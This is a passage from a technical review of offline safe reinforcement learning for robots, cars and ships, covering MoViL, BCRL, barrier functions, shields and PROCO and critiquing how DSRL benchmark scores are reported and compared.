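MoViL has the simplest policy of the group. Wang and Zhang discard every recorded trajectory with a total cost above 10, keep the 20% of the rest with the highest reward, and train a network to imitate them. The network outputs a mean action for each state and a single standard deviation for all states. Reward affects the policy only through this selection, so MoViL needs no reward critic.

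At run time, two classifiers estimate the probability that the mean action causes no violation and leads to a viable state. MoViL executes the action if the lower estimate is at least 0.99. The threshold that MoViL uses to label states can be much lower, at 0.1, because a viable state may have only a few safe actions in the data. An action with one possible outcome is either safe or unsafe, so its score should be close to 0 or 1.

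When outcomes are random, a threshold of 0.99 permits some risk at every step. If each action has a 1% chance of leading out of the viable set, the chance of leaving it at least once in 200 steps is 87%.

If the mean action fails the check, MoViL adds nine random changes to it and executes whichever of the ten actions has the lowest estimated cost. The fallback has several weaknesses:

- MoViL doesn't check the chosen action again, so it may execute one that the classifiers would reject even if another candidate would pass.
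- The cost critic assumes that the behaviour policy takes over after the next step. If the crews in the data were careless, even a good evasive action can look expensive.
- The candidates lie close to the imitated action. If the policy brakes at 1 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, a candidate that brakes at 4 m/s² would need a change of six standard deviations. MoViL also reuses the same nine random changes at every decision, so it doesn't get new chances to find one.

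Wang and Zhang compared the full method with two simpler versions on eight robot tasks. Imitation alone earned the most reward, but its average cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated cost reduced the cost but lost a lot of reward. The full method had the lowest cost of the three. The classifiers therefore add something the cost critic can't, and the policy does better when it keeps an imitated action that passes the check. The selection of trajectories also contributes a lot, since imitation alone stayed within the limit on average.

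### BCRL: reachability with a cost budget

The labels in FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL aim at zero violations, so they don't help when some cost is acceptable. BCRL extends reachability to a limit on total cost. Brahmanage and Kumar define $V_c^*(s)$ as the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_c^*(s,a)$ as the same quantity after taking action $a$. For a remaining budget $\delta$, the safe states and actions are

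$$S(\delta) = \{s : V_c^*(s) \le \delta\}, \qquad A(s,\delta) = \{a : Q_c^*(s,a) \le \delta\}.$$

A state is in the set if some policy can keep the future cost within the budget. Every such state has at least one safe action, because the action that minimizes $Q_c^*(s,a)$ has $Q_c^*(s,a) = V_c^*(s)$, which is within the budget.

The policy receives the remaining budget as part of the state and may choose only from $A(s,\delta)$. If each action has one possible outcome, the budget after a step with cost $c$ is

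$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - c}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ corrects for discounting. The cost from the next step onwards is multiplied by $\gamma$ when measured from the current step, so a remainder of $\delta - c$ at the current step covers a cost of $(\delta - c)/\gamma$ measured from the next step.

Suppose a ship starts with a budget of 10, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and one minute in a restricted zone has a cost of 1. After that minute, the budget is $(10 - 1)/0.99 \approx 9.09$. If the minimum future cost is 9.5 for a shortcut through the zone and 3 for a detour, the starting budget would have allowed both, but the policy may now take only the detour.

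With exact estimates, the ship never runs out of safe actions. If $Q_c^*(s,a) \le \delta$, the minimum cost from the next state is $(Q_c^*(s,a) - c)/\gamma$, which is at most the new budget $\delta'$. The next state is therefore safe under that budget.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 10 grows to $10/0.99^{100} = 27.3$ after 100 steps without cost. This growth is correct for a limit on discounted cost, but benchmark tests use the undiscounted total, so a policy that follows the rule exactly can still fail them.

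#### Why random outcomes need a different update

Suppose an action has no immediate cost. In 90% of cases it leads to open water, where the agent can avoid further cost, and in 10% it leads to a crowded channel, where even the best policy has a future cost of 50. The expected cost is $0.99 \times 0.1 \times 50 = 4.95$, so a budget of 10 allows the action. The simple update then gives a budget of 10.1 in both cases, which is more than enough in open water but too small for any action in the channel.

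The constraint itself isn't the problem, because it only limits the average. It would still hold if the policy had a budget of 50 in the channel and 5.67 in open water, since

$$0.99 \times (0.9 \times 5.67 + 0.1 \times 50) \approx 10.$$

The update must therefore depend on the next state as well as the action's cost. Brahmanage and Kumar include the next state in their general update rule and, when the dynamics are random, track a quantity other than the exact remaining budget.

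BCRL's policy must satisfy the restriction at every later step. In the earlier two-route example, an accurate critic for this problem would value the eastern route at 40 instead of 100 if the budget ruled out the shortcut. The budget is an input, so one trained policy works for different cost limits.

### Barrier functions: correcting an action

MoViL either accepts the policy's action or looks for another. A control barrier function allows a more precise correction. It is a function $B(s)$ that is zero or below in safe states and limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary:

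$$\frac{dB}{dt} \le -\kappa B(s), \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

$B$ is allowed to rise quickly far inside the safe region, but not at all at the boundary, where $B = 0$. Of the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter executes the one closest to the policy's choice. If the action affects the system linearly, finding it is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly.

The car's safety value can serve as a barrier function: $B = v^2/10 - x$ for speed $v$ and distance $x$. When the car brakes at $a$, the value changes at the rate $v - av/5$. With $\kappa = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition is $20 - 4a \le -B$. If the policy wants to coast, the filter applies the least braking that meets this condition:

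| Distance to the wall | $B$ | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | −20 | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | −10 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | −5 | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

The filter therefore starts to brake gently instead of waiting until full braking is necessary.

The calculation requires the rate of change of $B$, which depends on the dynamics. As Wang and Zhang note, V-OCBF therefore learns a dynamics model from the records as well as a barrier function. The safety guarantee for barrier functions assumes that the model is correct, every state in the safe region has an action that meets the condition, and the controller enforces the condition continuously. Learning from data satisfies these assumptions only approximately. If the model learned from dry roads and the road is wet, as in the earlier example, the filter treats distances between 40 and 50 metres as safe at 20 m/s, although the car cannot stop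 in time. The model also has to be most accurate near the boundary, where careful drivers leave few records.

### Shields: blocking actions that are too risky

A shield is a filter that blocks an action if the probability of a later violation is too high. Unlike a barrier function, it can handle random outcomes directly. Classical shielding requires a model with known transition probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) adapt shielding to recorded data in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

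Probabilities estimated from recorded data are uncertain, so a robust shield applies another form of pessimism and uses the worst probabilities consistent with the records. Suppose the shield blocks any action with a risk above 5%. If crews took an action 100 times in the same state and never ran aground, the risk is below 3% with 95% confidence, so the shield allows it. After only 10 safe attempts, the risk could be as high as 26%, so the shield blocks it.

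A guarantee for the whole policy needs more data, because the bounds must hold for every state-action pair at once. With 1,000 pairs and an overall confidence of 95%, a simple correction allows each bound an error probability of only 0.00005. It then takes 194 safe attempts, instead of 59, to show that an action's risk is below 5%. Risks also add up over a voyage, so the shield must calculate the chance of a violation at any later step, not just the next one.

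This calculation assumes that the state contains everything that affects the outcome, that the probabilities stay the same after training, and that violations are correctly marked in the data. It also uses counts, so for continuous states such as a ship's position and speed, someone has to group similar states. If a group contains both states where the ship can still stop and states where it can't, the shield's estimate averages the two and may be wrong for both.

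## How safe are the learned policies in benchmark tests?

FISOR, FASP, FOCAL and MoViL each kept average cost within the limit on every task in the main comparison of their own papers. The tasks come from DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A policy can break a constraint in every episode and still meet the limit, so these results are weaker evidence of safety than they sound.

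### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators, with a separate dataset for each task.

- Safety-Gymnasium has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a simulated point robot or car has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or move in a circle, at one of two levels of difficulty. In the other five, a robot has to move fast without breaking a speed limit.
- Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs along a corridor or around a circle. It incurs a cost for leaving the permitted area and, in the corridor, for going too fast.
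- MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road complexity with three traffic densities. The car incurs a cost for collisions and for leaving the road.

A name such as CarButton2 gives the agent, the task and the difficulty level, as *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) explains.

Episodes are shorter in Bullet-Safety-Gym than in Safety-Gymnasium, as *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes, and this may affect the results a lot. The circle tasks are almost identical in the two simulators, but many methods that are safe in Bullet-Safety-Gym fail in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues suspect that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps make training harder.

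The data came from seven online safe methods, trained on the tasks while the cost limit was gradually raised or lowered. The recordings were then merged, and many with similar total reward and cost were removed, leaving more than 75,000 episodes. The behaviour policy is therefore a mix of many controllers, ranging from safe to unsafe. Real archives are rarely so balanced. For example, most recorded voyages through a strait are routine.

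The benchmark scores a policy with total reward $R$ and total cost $C$ per episode by

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{l},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards on record for the task and $l$ is the cost limit. If rewards range from 200 to 1,000, a policy that earns 600 has a normalised reward of 0.5. An average cost of 3 gives a normalised cost of 0.3 with a limit of 10 and 0.6 with a limit of 5.

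Researchers usually train each method with three random seeds and run each policy for 20 episodes, so each score averages 60 episodes. Liu and colleagues also repeat the procedure for three cost limits and average the results. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators.

### Results

The table gives average normalised reward, then average normalised cost. It includes two older methods for contrast, CPQ and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT). CDT is a sequence model that generates actions to match a target reward and a target cost.

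| Paper and tasks | Cost limit | The paper's method | FISOR | CDT | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, 9 robot tasks | Not stated | FASP: 0.72, 0.08 | 0.48, 0.25 | 0.74, 1.11 | 0.16, 2.70 |
| Wang and Zhang, 8 Bullet tasks | 10 | MoViL: 0.56, 0.04 | 0.43, 0.17 | 0.73, 1.41 | 0.33, 3.10 |
| Wang and Zhang, 9 MetaDrive tasks | 10 | MoViL: 0.58, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.44, 1.18 | −0.06, 0.12 |
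| Keswani and colleagues, 9 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 10 | FOCAL: 0.47, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.05, 11.51 |
| Keswani and colleagues, 8 Bullet tasks | 5 | FOCAL: 0.54, 0.17 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.32, 5.28 |
| Keswani and colleagues, 9 MetaDrive tasks | 5 | FOCAL: 0.35, 0.70 | 0.36, 0.25 | 0.25, 1.45 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| Brahmanage and Kumar, 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 20, 40, 80 | BCRL: 0.38, 0.57 | – | 0.54, 1.06 | – |
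| Brahmanage and Kumar, 8 Bullet tasks | 10, 20, 40 | BCRL: 0.58, 0.67 | – | 0.68, 1.04 | – |
| Brahmanage and Kumar, 9 MetaDrive tasks | 10, 20, 40 | BCRL: 0.69, 0.81 | – | 0.42, 0.80 | – |

CDT often earns the most reward but tends to exceed the cost limit. CPQ's safety varies widely between tasks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its normalised cost was 9.66 on CarButton1 and 12.51 on CarButton2, but it was close to 0 on MetaDrive because the policy achieved almost nothing there. They attribute this to errors in the cost critic, which can make a policy either unsafe or too cautious.

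FASP earned more reward than FISOR on all nine tasks, but its advantage in cost depends on one task, AntRun, where Tao and colleagues report a normalised cost of 2.31 for FISOR. On the other eight tasks, FISOR's average cost was below 0.01 and FASP's was 0.08.

MoViL had a higher average reward and a lower average cost than FISOR in each simulator. FISOR exceeded the cost limit on one of Wang and Zhang's MetaDrive tasks, with a cost of 1.26. FOCAL had a higher reward than FISOR on the robot tasks, but on MetaDrive its reward was about the same and its cost was almost three times as high.

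BCRL met the cost limit on all 28 tasks in its main results table. Its costs are higher because it is designed to keep them just below the limit of 1, whereas FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL are designed to bring them to zero.

The average cost over three runs can also meet the limit when one of the policies doesn't. FOCAL's mean cost on CarButton2 was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.41 across runs. If all three policies had met the limit, the standard deviation could have been at most 0.16, so at least one policy exceeded the limit. On CarGoal2, the mean was 0.65 and the standard deviation was 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one policy must have had a cost of about 1.9 and the other two almost none. By the same reasoning, at least one policy exceeded the limit on five of FOCAL's 26 tasks. At least one FISOR policy also exceeded it on CarGoal1, where the mean cost was 0.83 and the standard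 deviation was 0.57.

Liu and colleagues provide a simple baseline for judging these results, a network trained to imitate only the recorded episodes that met the cost limit. Its average cost was 0.75 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.82 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.58 in MetaDrive. It failed on some tasks, with a cost of 3.38 on CarCircle2, and its reward was often low. Still, it shows that a policy can meet the limit on most tasks without safety labels or critics. Tao and colleagues include this baseline. In the main comparisons for FISOR and FOCAL, the only imitation baseline is trained on the whole dataset, which makes it much easier to beat on safety.

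### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

It's tempting to read down the table and conclude that MoViL is safer than FASP, and FASP safer than FOCAL. But the papers use different tasks and limits, and they disagree about the same method on the same task. These are FISOR's scores on AntRun:

- Zheng and colleagues, who developed FISOR, report a reward of 0.45 and a normalised cost of 0.03.
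- Wang and Zhang report the same reward, but a cost of 0.76.
- Tao and colleagues report a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 2.31.

Different cost limits don't explain the differences in FISOR's scores. FISOR doesn't use the limit in training, so its actual cost should be about the same in every paper. Zheng and colleagues' score, with a limit of 5, corresponds to an average cost of 0.15 per episode. Wang and Zhang's, with a limit of 10, corresponds to 7.6, about 50 times as much. Tao and colleagues would have needed a limit of about 0.06 to get their score from a cost of 0.15. Neither of the later papers explains the difference, which could come from the settings, the software or the choice of when to stop training.

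Where the actual costs do agree, the limit alone can change a score by a factor of three or more. If a policy ignores the limit and costs $C$ per episode, averaging over limits of 10, 20 and 40 gives

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{10} + \frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40}\right) \approx \frac{C}{17.1}.$$

With a single limit of 5, the same policy scores $C/5$, which is 3.4 times as high. For example, plain imitation's average cost on the eight Bullet tasks was 3.36 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 10.58 in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

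Averaging scores over several cost limits can also make a policy look safe when it breaks the strictest limit. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a policy with a constant cost of 15 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which counts as safe because it is below 1.

Researchers often copy baseline scores instead of running the methods again. Koirala and colleagues, for example, state that they took theirs from the DSRL paper. This saves computing time and is reasonable if the test conditions match. In some of the later tables, they may not:

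- Most of the CDT scores in Tao and colleagues' comparison match Liu and colleagues' averages over three limits. If FASP's own scores come from a single limit, the two are not comparable.
- One CDT score in the same comparison looks like a copying error. The cost on the HalfCheetah speed task is 1.01, whereas Liu and colleagues report 0.01. With their number, CDT's average cost would be 1.00 instead of 1.11, just within the limit.
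- On five Bullet tasks, Wang and Zhang's scores for CPQ are identical to Zheng and colleagues' scores to two decimal places, in both reward and cost. But one paper uses a limit of 10 and the other a limit of 5. If Wang and Zhang reused the scores without converting them, the costs in their table are twice as high as they should be. On DroneCircle, the corrected cost would be 0.65, which is safe, instead of 1.29.

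The most useful comparisons are therefore those within one paper, and even there only between methods that the researchers ran under the same conditions.

### What "safe" means in these tests

Reachability theory is about avoiding every violation, but a policy counts as safe in DSRL if its average cost per episode is within the limit. If each violating step costs 1 and the limit is 10, a policy that breaks a constraint ten times in every episode has a normalised cost of 1 and passes.

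Zheng and colleagues chose limits of 5 and 10 for a stricter test than DSRL's usual limits provide. These limits bring the test closer to the theory but still allow violations. Keswani and colleagues say that their results show safety by DSRL's standard, not that the policy satisfies the constraint in every state.

Even a very low normalised cost does not show how often violations occur. MoViL's normalised cost of 0.04 on the Bullet tasks means an average cost of 0.4 per episode. If each violating step has a cost of 1, that average could come from one violation in each of 40% of the episodes, or from 20 violations in each of 2% of them. To distinguish these cases, the papers would have to report the share of episodes with any violation and the cost of the worst episode.

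A policy with a reported cost of 0.00 can still have violated the safety constraints. With a cost limit of 10, two violating steps in 60 episodes give a normalised cost of 0.003, which rounds to 0.00.

### How much 60 episodes can show

Suppose a policy really does complete 60 independent episodes without a violation. If its true probability of a violation per episode is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

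$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.049.$$

A policy with no violations in 60 test episodes could still have a violation in about one episode in 20. If one of the 60 episodes has a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate rises to nearly 8%.

The 60 episodes also come from three different policies, so anyone who deploys one of them has only 20 episodes of evidence about it. With no violations in 20 episodes, the upper bound on its violation rate is still 14%. Three training runs also provide little evidence about how often training a new policy would go wrong.

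Running more test episodes in a simulator is an easy way to bound the violation rate more tightly. If 2,995 independent episodes contain no violations, the rate is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence. The extra episodes need no new training, so running them would take little work compared with developing the method. They would still cover only the starting conditions and behaviour that the simulator produces.

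### Tests with less data

Tao and colleagues also trained FASP on subsets of the datasets for three MetaDrive tasks with medium road complexity. With a quarter of the data, FASP still met the cost limit and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. A policy trained to imitate safe episodes no longer met the limit. They attribute FASP's performance to the extra state-action pairs it generates, but they didn't repeat the test without the generator.

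They present this as a test of how FASP handles unfamiliar situations, but it may be an easy one. MetaDrive has about 1,000 recorded episodes per task, so a quarter is about 250. If the quarter is a random sample, it probably still contains most types of behaviour, with fewer examples of each. Removing all the episodes with a certain type of behaviour would be a harder test.

Wang and Zhang report a similar result for MoViL on three tasks, but they reduced the data only for the classifiers that check states and actions. The imitation policy and the cost critic still learned from the full data. Their test therefore shows that the safety check needs little data, but not that the whole method can work with little data.

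### Ships in the Singapore Strait

To test BCRL, Brahmanage and Kumar trained it and three other methods on recorded voyages in the strait, then compared the resulting routes with the crews' routes. In this table, "close quarters" means coming too close to another vessel.

| Controller | Success rate | Close-quarters rate | Average distance from the crew's route | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
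| Recorded crews | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 m | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 0.88 | 0.26 | 52 m | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 0.73 | 0.23 | 87 m | 5.7 m/s |
| LSPC | 0.23 | 0.17 | 252 m | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 0.00 | 0.11 | 371 m | 21.4 m/s |

BCRL had the highest success rate of the learned methods and stayed closest to the crews' routes. It also had the highest close-quarters rate of the four, though a little lower than the crews' own.

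The close-quarters rate is misleading on its own because a ship that leaves the traffic lanes meets fewer vessels. CCAC had the lowest rate, but it never completed the task, and its average speed of 21.4 m/s (about 42 knots) is unrealistic for most merchant ships. The comparison between BCRL and CAPS is more informative because both usually succeeded. Their close-quarters rates were 0.26 and 0.23, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, so the test doesn't show a clear difference in safety.

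The results suggest that BCRL learned to sail much like the crews, though slightly more slowly and with slightly fewer close encounters. This is useful for a method that learned only from records. But a close-quarters rate of 0.26 is far from the zero-violation standard of reachability theory, and the test used recorded traffic instead of a real ship.

### Emergency manoeuvres with a real vehicle

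*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* includes tests on real hardware. The task is to avoid an obstacle on a slippery road. Braking or steering too gently leads to a collision, but steering too hard can make the car spin.

The method therefore combines two constraint functions. The first, $h_{\text{env}}$, treats the car and the obstacle as rectangles and measures how far they overlap or how far apart they are. The second, $h_{\text{chassis}}$, uses the speed and the grip of the tyres to measure how close the car is to becoming unstable. Both are positive when the car breaks the constraint. After scaling them to similar sizes, the method combines them with a smooth version of the maximum:

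$$h = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(e^{\kappa h_{\text{env}}} + e^{\kappa h_{\text{chassis}}}\right).$$

The result is always slightly higher than the larger of the two values, so it is conservative. With $\kappa = 10$, for example, values of −0.3 and −0.1 give −0.087. If both values are −0.05, the result is 0.019, so the car counts as unsafe even though it does not yet violate either constraint.

The method learns a safety value for this combined function from recordings of a real vehicle in extreme manoeuvres. It then trains a driving policy with this value as a cost, using Stooke and colleagues' version of the Lagrange multiplier.

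The policy reached the goal more often, steered more smoothly and kept larger safety margins than the baselines, both in simulation and in the real vehicle. This suggests that a safety value learned from recorded data can be useful outside a simulator.

This result is weaker evidence for fully offline methods, because only the safety value is learned offline. The policy is trained with soft actor-critic, which normally learns by interacting with its environment. The Lagrange multiplier also limits the cost only on average, so the policy can still leave the learned safe set. The tests of FISOR, FASP, FOCAL and MoViL were all run in simulation, and Tao and colleagues list trials on real robots as future work.

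## What happens when the data contain few or no violations?

Safety labels spread backwards from recorded violations, so a dataset without violations gives them no starting point. Such datasets are normal where violations are expensive. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose supervisors stop it whenever it is about to hit something. Each recording ends in a state that breaks no constraint, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle.

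### A recording that ends just before a crash

Suppose a car coasts towards a wall at 20 m/s, with one recorded step every 0.1 seconds. Its own brakes slow it by 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. A supervisor has a separate emergency brake that is twice as strong and needs 20 metres. The supervisor pulls it when the car is 26 metres from the wall, and the recording ends there.

| Distance to the wall | True safety value | Recorded cost | Label from the recording |
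|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | −20 | 0 | Safe |
| 42 m | −2 | 0 | Safe |
| 38 m | 2 | 0 | Safe (wrong) |
| 26 m | 14 | 0 | Safe (wrong) |

A controller with only the car's own brakes cannot recover from the last seven recorded states (38 to 26 metres). FISOR, FASP and MoViL would all label these states safe. In FISOR, $h$ is −1 at every step, and a safety value of −1 everywhere satisfies the update exactly. FASP's score is 0 because no cost follows. MoViL's targets are 1 in every round, unless someone has marked the supervisor's stop as a failure. A policy trained on these labels will keep coasting at 30 metres if coasting earns more reward than braking.

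Replacing a yes-or-no cost with a distance measure doesn't solve the problem. With $h = -x$, the highest value of $h$ in the recording is −26, so every state still looks safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses such a continuous function, but its data come from extreme manoeuvres, and training gives extra weight to states near the safety boundary. An archive of interrupted recordings may contain few such states.

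Expert interventions are one source of the missing information. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes a driving system in which an expert takes over when preset conditions signal that the policy has failed. The system saves the second of driving before each takeover. For the car above, that second runs from 46 to 26 metres, so it includes every unrecoverable state and a few viable ones. The paper uses these recordings to retrain the driving model, but they could also serve as safety labels.

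People can also label the data after collection. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) relies on an annotator who marks failures in a robot's observations. *OSIL* (2026) infers a cost from whole trajectories that someone has labelled undesirable, and tolerates some wrong labels. These two methods need examples of bad behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) instead starts from safe demonstrations, generates unsafe trajectories, and looks for a set of unsafe regions that fits both. Xue and colleagues' PROCO also generates violations, but starts from a plain-language description of the hazard.

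### How PROCO creates violations

PROCO first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It trains seven networks on the recorded transitions and keeps the five that predict best on data held out from training.

A language model then writes the cost function. It receives an explanation of each number in the state, a description of the constraint, and an instruction to count near-violations as unsafe. It returns a short program that outputs 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

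PROCO tests this program on the data. The program has to flag every one of a small set of unsafe transitions, at most 100, and between 10% and 30% of the states in the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to a maximum of ten queries. In one task, a robot has to push a box while staying more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not touching pillars. The language model needed three attempts:

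| Attempt | Flagged distance from a hazard | Flagged distance from a pillar | Share of safe data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% (too low) |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% (too high) |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted |

Next, PROCO simulates new steps. For each one, it draws a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, adds random noise to the action and predicts the next state with five networks. If the cost function flags any of the five predictions, PROCO keeps the step as an unsafe example. Otherwise, it discards the step. One round covers 500,000 simulated steps. PROCO also relabels the recorded states with the new cost function.

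Finally, PROCO learns safety values from the recorded and simulated steps together. Its update is the discounted safety update with one change:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\; V_h(s'_1),\; \dots,\; V_h(s'_5)\big\}.$$

Here $s'_1$ to $s'_5$ are the next states that the five networks predict, and $V_h$ at each state is the minimum of $Q_h$ over actions. The update therefore uses the most dangerous prediction. Suppose a car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes for one second. Four networks predict that it will be 32.5 metres away at 15 m/s, where the safety value is −10. The fifth predicts weaker braking, with the car 31 metres away at 18 m/s and a safety value of $32.4 - 31 = 1.4$. The update uses 1.4, so one pessimistic network can make the action look unsafe.

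PROCO estimates the minimum over actions with FISOR's expectile losses. It uses the worst prediction only for simulated steps, because the next state of a recorded step is known. The reward critic and the policy learn only from recorded data, so PROCO can supply safety values to several existing methods.

### The theorems and the case for a wider hazard

Theorem 4.4 states when PROCO's labels catch every unrecoverable state. It assumes, as FASP's reward bound does, that a violation follows within $H^*$ steps whatever the controller does. It also assumes that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, every action in an unrecoverable state then has a positive safety value. The exact condition is

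$$\gamma^{H^*} > \frac{-h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}},$$

where $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the values of $h$ for safe and unsafe states. With FISOR's values of −1 and 25 and a discount factor of 0.99, this holds for up to 324 steps. With values of −1 and 1, it holds for only 68.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that viable states will keep a safe label. Its proof also relies on simulating every combination of the networks' predictions, which with five networks and ten steps means almost ten million paths from each state. The experiments simulate only one step.

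Theorem 4.7 allows the model to be wrong. Let $\delta$ be the largest average error of the model in one step, and let $K$ measure how strongly the expected value of $h$ can change when the distribution of states changes. If an unrecoverable state leads to a violation after $t$ steps, its safety value is at least

$$(1-\gamma^t)\,h_{\min} + \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] - \gamma^t\, t\,K\,\delta.$$

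The last term grows with the number of steps because each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error. (Xue and colleagues measure $\delta$ as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, for which the proof doesn't work. It works if $\delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any event.)

This is why PROCO's cost function is meant to be stricter than the real constraint. A car 38 metres from the wall at 20 m/s hits it after 32 steps of full braking. If the cost function flags everything within 28 metres of the wall, the car reaches a flagged state after only six steps, so the same model has to predict fewer steps. With $h$ between −1 and 25, $K$ is at most 26. For $\delta = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the lower bound on the safety value is −6.3 for 32 steps, which doesn't determine the label, and 17.6 for six steps,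 which guarantees the label "unsafe".

### Results on data without violations

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks from DSRL. They removed all the unsafe data except 100 unsafe transitions per task, which they used to check the cost function. They then trained FISOR, LSPC and CAPS with and without PROCO. CAPS learns several policies and picks an action at run time to suit the cost limit. They scored all the methods with a cost limit of 10 per episode.

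| Method | Reward and cost alone | Tasks within the limit | Reward and cost with PROCO | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50, 10.70 | 0 | 0.14, 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38, 4.96 | 1 | 0.11, 0.69 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38, 6.99 | 2 | 0.19, 1.44 | 8 |

FISOR met the limit on every task in its own paper. When trained without unsafe data, it failed on all 17 tasks and did worse than plain imitation, which had an average cost of 4.44. CDT and CCAC also failed on most tasks, with average costs of 7.84 and 12.55.

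Xue and colleagues report improvements in safety performance of 427% for CAPS, 555% for LSPC and 1,011% for FISOR. These percentages are the drop in average normalised cost multiplied by 100, so 427% means the average fell by 4.27 cost limits, or about 43 units of cost per episode. In relative terms, cost fell by 86% for CAPS, 79% for LSPC and 94% for FISOR. These are large reductions, but the published percentages partly reflect how high each method's cost was beforehand.

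The loss of reward is also large. FISOR with PROCO had a normalised reward of at most 0.03 on six tasks, so some of its safety comes from achieving very little. The trade was better on other tasks, such as the one where a four-legged robot has to run below a speed limit. There, reward fell from 1.01 to 0.52 and normalised cost from 10.47 to 0. Average cost was within the limit on 15 tasks, but on at least four of them the results vary too much between training runs for all three policies to have met it.

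Adding PROCO made some policies less safe. On the two-legged walking robot, LSPC's cost rose from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83. Xue and colleagues prove that if adding PROCO lowers a recorded state's safety value, the value stays positive, and they conclude that model errors can't make the policy less safe. However, the proof covers only the values, not the policies that different methods build from them.

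FISOR's cost remained high when the data contained only a few violations. With 10% of the unsafe data restored, its average cost was about 7, compared with about 0.75 when PROCO was added. With all of the unsafe data restored, adding PROCO lowered both cost and reward, so it was no longer clearly the better choice.

### Which parts matter

Xue and colleagues removed or changed parts of FISOR with PROCO on the same 17 tasks:

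| Version | Average reward | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No simulated steps | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| No relabelling of recorded data | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| No instruction to flag near-violations | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checks on the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Two simulated steps instead of one | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Five simulated steps instead of one | 0.15 | 4.41 |

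Relabelling the recorded data with the cost function, without any simulation, lowers FISOR's average cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93% of the total reduction. This makes sense because the cost function has to flag at least 10% of the recorded states, and the labels can spread backwards from those. Without the simulated steps, though, only seven tasks are within the cost limit, instead of 15.

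Average cost varied with the language model, from 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.61 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. More chances to correct the program had a larger effect, reducing cost from 1.45 with no feedback to 0.90 with five rounds and 0.60 with ten.

Longer simulations show the model error that Theorem 4.7 describes. With five steps, results stayed safe on the speed-limit tasks because the model predicts those robots well. Results on the navigation tasks became much worse, with a normalised cost of 13.28 on CarButton2.

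### What PROCO depends on

The description of the hazard has to be complete, and the state has to contain the information it refers to. If a description for a ship includes the shore but not shallow water, the cost function won't account for shallow water. The test on unsafe transitions would reveal the omission only if some of those transitions involve running aground in shallows. If the data contain no violations, the 10% to 30% rule is the only check left.

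Even a correct description may not match the data exactly. For the two-legged robot, the state gives the speed at the end of each step, but the robot can exceed the speed limit during the step. A program with a 5% safety margin flagged 98 of the 100 unsafe transitions, and one with a 10% margin flagged 99. The language model then raised the margin to 15%.

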